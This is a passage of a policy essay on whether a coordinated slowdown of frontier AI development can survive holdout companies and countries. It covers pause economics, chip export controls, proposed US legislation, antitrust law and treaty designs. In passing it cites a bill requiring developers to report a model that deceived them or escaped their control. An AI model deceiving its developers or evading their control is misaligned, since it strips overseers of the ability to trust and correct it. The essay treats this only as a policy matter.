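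A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each would pay at most 1.5 for inspections. At the price Gan assumes, that buys inspections that would take 18 months on average to discover a secret advance. They need 6.89 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the chance needed to prevent cheating. Once the window is shorter than that, which happens in month 18.9 of the example, inspections good enough to prevent cheating cost more than the pause is worth.

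The date is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
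| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of inspections for illustration and did not estimate them. The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader, although the leader's computing power grows too. If that window shrinks in a similar way, the pause can hold only until month 12.4. The example treats being overtaken for a while as decisive, even though the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts. A government that cared only about building such AI first would have less to fear from a follower's cheating.

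The prediction that the window will shrink is more reliable than any of these dates, because it depends only on growing computing power and a follower able to use it. The shrinking window also affects members that leave an outsider alone. In the 1930s, the naval powers could tolerate Japan outside their treaty as long as they had time to respond to its battleships. Paused AI developers would have less time to respond to a rival with each passing month, unless they or their governments also limited how much computing power the rival could acquire.

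### Better methods, more chips and stolen models

Events in late 2026 were a first, imperfect test of how much Chinese developers depend on American work. OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation, and on 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Zhipu (Z.ai) did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month as planned. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on those defences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

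The same report says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says defences against distillation mainly affect smaller updates in the near term. Limits on computing power would do more to hold back the large training runs that new flagship models need.

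These reports support ChinaTalk's side of the argument, but they come from anonymous sources and are mostly about delays that have not happened yet, and developers everywhere miss deadlines. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, a developer deprived of outputs and chips can make up some of the loss with better methods.

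ChinaTalk doubts that better methods would give outsiders the lead. Developers that are short of computing power have no obvious advantage in finding more efficient techniques, since those with more can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. mtslive's *America First*, a blog post from August 2026, makes both points about Moonshot's Kimi K3. It says the model borrowed something from American ones, but that several techniques now central to American models came from China. (Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.)

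The argument about experiments is weaker during a pause than before one. If members stop running large experiments, outsiders will make a greater share of new discoveries. Members could adopt the published discoveries when they resumed, but some might take months of practice to use well.

Access to chips probably constrains outsiders more than access to ideas. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both would leave China with a little over half its present supply. On the earlier estimate of about three months per doubling, that would set its developers back nearly three months, though the loss would fall much more heavily on companies such as Moonshot that rent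 most of their computing power.

China's own chips could not replace this supply quickly. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs. Even if the shortage protects the agreement's members during a six-month pause, it may not protect them during a five-year one.

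A pause could even help outsiders get chips. If the members trained fewer models, they might rent less computing power and bring down its price. Outsiders could then rent more, much as a cartel's rivals produce more when the cartel cuts its output. The effect would probably be small at present. Amazon says it won't be able to meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next, so other American customers would take most of what the members gave up.

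An outsider could undo a pause much faster through theft than through research, because stealing the members' best model would let it catch up at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that even under their system of protected chips, compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model. A rule that delays releases would make theft more tempting, because the best models would stay inside the companies for longer. One theft would remove the members' lead, but it wouldn't give the outsider the computing power it needs to build the next model.

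### Staff, money and American outsiders

Engineers and investors who dislike a pause might move to a developer outside it. According to ChinaTalk, the revenue American companies lost probably would not all go to Chinese companies, which are still far behind. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A shortage of chips may also drive engineers away from China. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that talented people will move abroad, where the computing power is.

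An American developer outside the agreement would be more attractive to engineers than a Chinese one, because they could join it without leaving the country. It could also buy or rent the same chips as the members, and it would have less ground to make up. If it were three months behind the members and kept working at the same pace, it would undo 75 per cent of a one-year pause, compared with 42 per cent for a Chinese developer seven months behind.

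A company such as Meta or SpaceXAI has enough computing power to advance at the frontier by itself, so the members of an agreement could not count on their own slowdown to hold it back. The argument that followers depend on leaders is much stronger for Moonshot. If either Meta or SpaceXAI stayed outside an agreement that included every other leading American developer, it could therefore undo more of the agreement's effect than all the Chinese companies together.

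## Whether AI holdouts can be compelled or induced to join

Meta and SpaceXAI, which could do the most to undo an American slowdown, are subject to American law. Moonshot and DeepSeek are largely outside it, but they need chips that American companies design. Different holdouts therefore require different policy tools, and no single government controls all of them.

### A law that binds every developer

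In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to make safety rules compulsory. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He argues that one company that ignores its promises could endanger the public, and he compares AI with aviation and medicines, where safety rules are compulsory, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants a law for frontier developers only, with five elements:

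- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and not only when they release it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer, with access like an employee's.
- A developer with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
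- An agency would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that the power to block training and the capability limits together come close to a licence to train. In September, Amodei also considered capping the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. He now prefers capability limits because they reward a company for making its models safer. He has not proposed figures for these limits.

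Capability limits set by law would also cover holdouts. The law would bind any American company that reached the limit, including one founded next year, so nobody would have to list the members in advance, and a company could not escape by declining to sign. The European Union's AI Act already applies to Meta in this way, even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice.

Compelling a company to take part does not make it comply in good faith. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to game if they chose to. He also reports that the evaluators now inside the laboratories lack the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Amodei's model for the evaluators is banking supervision, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*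 that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Blocking a training run would be such a penalty, if an agency were willing to do it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes flexible limits on AI's lead over people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. It will publish its progress on perplexity, its proposed measure of capability, so that others can at least see how fast it is moving.

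Parekh notes that the statement includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. A developer that disagreed could carry on. OpenAI has described the downside of acting without the others, but it has not said how to make them join.

### Who pays for the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that compliance is a fixed cost that large developers can absorb but start-ups cannot. He also argues that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

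Anthropic's spending gives an idea of the possible cost. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half for one that takes in $400 million.

The objection about custom models mostly doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal, because he would exempt smaller companies. A start-up would face the rules only when it approached the frontier, and by then it would already be spending very large sums on training. Sacks's argument is stronger for a company just below the threshold, which might stay there to avoid the expense of complying. The exemption could also leave out some risky models. As VandeHei and Allen mention, safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially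 ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

The American Conservative also objects to who does the evaluating. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that METR's work is biased, but a rival legally required to admit evaluators would want a say in choosing them, and a government agency could choose them while arousing less suspicion than Anthropic would.

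### What Washington has done

The executive branch has already shown that it can stop a frontier developer. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration, which had no law designed for the purpose, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models in June, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria.

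This is good evidence that the government can compel a developer, but poor evidence that it can sustain a joint slowdown. A company considering restraint needs to know that its rivals will face the same limits next year, which it cannot know if officials decide each case privately and may reverse themselves after a few meetings.

A statute would be more dependable, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one. Several bills were on the table:

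| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set federal safety rules for frontier developers and override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Casar–Sanders bill | Ban superintelligent AI permanently |
| MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills | Tighten controls on exports of chips and related technology |

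The first of these, the FRONTIER Act, came out of months of negotiation between a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A developer would have to report if a model was stolen, if it deceived the developer or if the developer lost control of it, even if nobody was harmed. The blog post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events. Such rules would reveal what a holdout was doing but would not slow it down.

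Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, so he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on building superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would treat all American companies alike, but it would also give any that hoped to build superintelligence a stronger motive to move abroad or work in secret.

The prospects for a law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

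Federal law could also weaken the rules that holdouts already face. Three states had passed frontier safety laws by August. Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden much state law. The blogger thezvi judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than passing no law.

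Demis Hassabis has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a compromise between self-regulation and a new agency. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal regulator. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. An AI equivalent would draw on the industry's expertise, and the law would require companies to join. Without that requirement, it would be another voluntary industry body like the Frontier Model Forum.

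### Whether competitors may slow down together

Until Congress acts, developers that want to slow down together must do so by private agreement. In September Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold some agreements between competitors illegal, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether the parties had good reasons. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

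Safety is a weaker legal defence for limiting competition than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said that a race makes them careless.

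Agreements to hold back a technology have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the American government accused the largest carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. These cases concerned technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology they consider dangerous. A court might care about this difference, but it would probably still ask what customers lost.

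Antitrust law usually allows competitors to do joint research on safety, warn each other about attacks and develop technical standards, provided they don't use the meetings to divide customers or agree on prices. American officials say safety work needs no exemption from that law, and have called joint pacing "moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep competitors out. They may well be right about safety work, but that doesn't mean companies could legally agree on when to train their next models, which is the form of cooperation that would slow them down. A September 2026 lawsuit over pacing made the legal risk of such an agreement harder to dismiss, since successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. By November lawyers were publishing advice on the subject, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and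 Serafino, 2026).

Each holdout that joins a slowdown makes it more effective but also makes it look more like an illegal cartel. An agreement that leaves out important competitors gives its members little power over the market, because customers can buy elsewhere. In the earlier example of a cartel whose rivals had fixed capacity, the cartel earned more when its rivals could supply less. A minimum-participation clause would reassure the companies that no rival could take advantage of them, but a prosecutor could read it as proof that they meant to leave customers no alternative.

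Companies can avoid making an agreement by acting separately. If OpenAI publishes its progress and Anthropic independently decides to slow down after reading it, they have not necessarily agreed to anything. But even a public offer can cause legal difficulties. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to stop a price war. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did is also a conditional offer made in public, but its purpose is very different. No court has decided how the law would treat it.

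A government order would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with each other. They may also lobby for such a law together. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve certain voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress designed the Act mainly to increase production, so it would be hard to justify using it to slow an industry.

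An antitrust exemption would help only companies that already want to join. It would let OpenAI and Anthropic plan a slowdown without fear of a lawsuit, but Meta could still refuse. A mandate would apply to Meta too.

### Chips and computing power as pressure

The American government controls exports of advanced chips. Its rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology, which lets it control much of what other countries may sell to China. In his November essay, Amodei asked the government to use these powers more fully. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models.

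Part of this may soon become law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers were negotiating to add the three chip bills to defence legislation that had to pass before the end of 2026. One proposal would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, which should make smuggling harder.

The evidence in the previous section suggests that losing smuggled and rented chips would set Chinese developers back by about three months. But slowing an outsider down is different from persuading it to join. Amodei defends the controls as a way to slow Chinese developers and so lower the offset rate. He argues that if the controls preserve the American lead, American companies have room to develop their models more carefully.

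Chip controls would put pressure on China to join an agreement only if joining eased them. Suppose an outsider gains 4 by staying out but loses 5 without access to chips. If the restrictions end when it joins, joining leaves it 1 better off. If they continue either way, joining leaves it 4 worse off. In the earlier notation, the penalty P then drops out of the joining condition, and the members have to offer a payment S greater than F. American chip controls have so far followed national-security policy, and no Chinese developer can have them lifted by agreeing to pace its work.

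Offering to relax the controls in return for membership would correct this, but a government could take the chips and then cheat. If restoring the smuggled and rented chips gave Chinese developers back their three months, that government would keep the gain. Members could reduce this risk by releasing chips in stages, or by supplying only chips that report how their owners use them, but either measure would make the offer less attractive to the outsider.

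China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. Weeks later it suspended them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. As with the global minimum tax, an outsider raised the economic cost of a penalty for the countries that imposed it. Export restrictions also lose chip sellers business, and Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have opposed each other on China all year.

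Withholding computing power would work less well against American holdouts. Meta and SpaceXAI run their own large data centres, so a cloud company could not stop them by refusing service. Smaller developers that rent computing power are easier to pressure. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to cut off a company that would not join, the agreement might be an illegal boycott. Only the government could safely make membership a condition of buying or renting chips in the United States.

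### Countries outside a treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and co-authors drafted a treaty that directly addresses non-members, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track chips to verify that members kept to the limits. Members could keep using safe existing AI systems.

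Scher and co-authors propose that members keep AI chips from countries that stay out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with measures such as trade restrictions and use sabotage or force as a last resort. The proposed treaty relies on a much harsher penalty than any agreement in the earlier sections.

Such a threat is believable only against some countries. If governments were convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, the benefit B of stopping an outsider would be enormous. But attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war, so C would be enormous too. Members could more easily deter a small country that wanted to host developers fleeing the rules. They could not safely coerce China or the United States, so both would have to join willingly at the start. Scher and co-authors acknowledge that governments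 still lack the political will for such an agreement.

Inspections affect that willingness in two ways. They reassure a government that others will keep their promises, but they also expose its own secrets. Gan's illustrative payoffs from the previous section can show the balance. A country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 0.6 if it waits while the other advances, and 1.0 if both race. Suppose it joins, expects to comply, and believes with probability p that the other side will comply too. If it counts the exposure of its secrets as a cost v, joining beats racing when

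0.6 + 1.9p − v > 1.0

With no inspections and no exposure, it joins if p is above 21 per cent. If v is 0.5, p has to exceed 47 per cent, and if v is 1.0, p has to exceed 74 per cent. Inspections that raise p from 30 to 90 per cent are worth 1.14 to the country, so it should prefer them to an uninspected treaty as long as v is less than that. (The calculation leaves out the temptation to cheat, which inspections also reduce.)

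The experience of evaluators in American companies suggests that v is not small. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for inspection by people they largely trusted, yet still limited what those people could see. A Chinese company would have more reason to worry about inspectors whose findings might reach American competitors or intelligence agencies. Methods that confirm a training run's computing power without revealing the model would help more than broader access.

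Talks between the two governments are still far from such a treaty. After President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, along with further talks that it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. Each country would want the channel even if the other kept racing, so their willingness to set it up is weak evidence about whether they would accept limits.

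Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed it. Nearly every government could sign such a pact because it doesn't specify what they would have to stop doing. It might start with many members and weak requirements and become stricter later, as the ozone treaty did.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States might do better to put serious domestic regulation of its AI companies before an international agreement, reversing the order in their earlier plan. Like ChinaTalk, they expect an American slowdown to slow China somewhat too. A slowdown might also make an American proposal easier to accept, as reciprocal limits would have done in the sealing dispute of the 1890s.

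In his essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He does not say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and thezvi would like him to. If he would favour one, Chinese participation is the main obstacle. If he thinks AI's benefits would make even a universal pause a mistake, recruiting holdouts would not change his mind.

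### How the conditions compare with earlier cases

The ozone treaty is the clearest case in which pressure and payment got almost every country to join. The several conditions that made this possible hold to different degrees for AI.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | A US law for American developers | Pressure on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest parties start inside | Yes | Yes, because the law would bind them all at once | No |
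| An outsider can end the penalty by complying | Yes | Yes | Not under current chip controls |
| Those imposing the penalty gain by it | Yes, it protected their companies' sales | The public gains if the rules reduce the danger | Partly, since a longer lead comes at the cost of lost sales |
| Outsiders have little power to retaliate | Yes | Mostly, though companies can sue and lobby | No |
| Others can see whether a party complies | Mostly | Only with inspectors inside the companies | Poorly |
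| There is a cheap substitute for what parties give up | Yes | No | No |

The first four rows favour an American law, so the difficulty there is passing it. The companies it would bind could not impose tariffs on the government or cut off its metals supply, but they can spend money on elections, and officials who fear losing to China may side with them without being persuaded. The law's supporters therefore stand to gain from Chinese participation even though the law would not depend on it, because each sign that China will slow down weakens the best argument against the bill.

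Hardly any of the conditions hold for China now. American officials could change one by offering access to chips in return for verified limits, but they can do little about China's power to retaliate. Nobody can offer either country an adequate substitute for the most capable AI. DuPont could sell refrigerator makers another chemical that did the same job, but a government that gives up a more capable model also gives up the military and economic advantages it expected. A safer way to build equally capable systems would come closest to such a substitute, which is one reason to use any slowdown for safety research and to share the results with outsiders.
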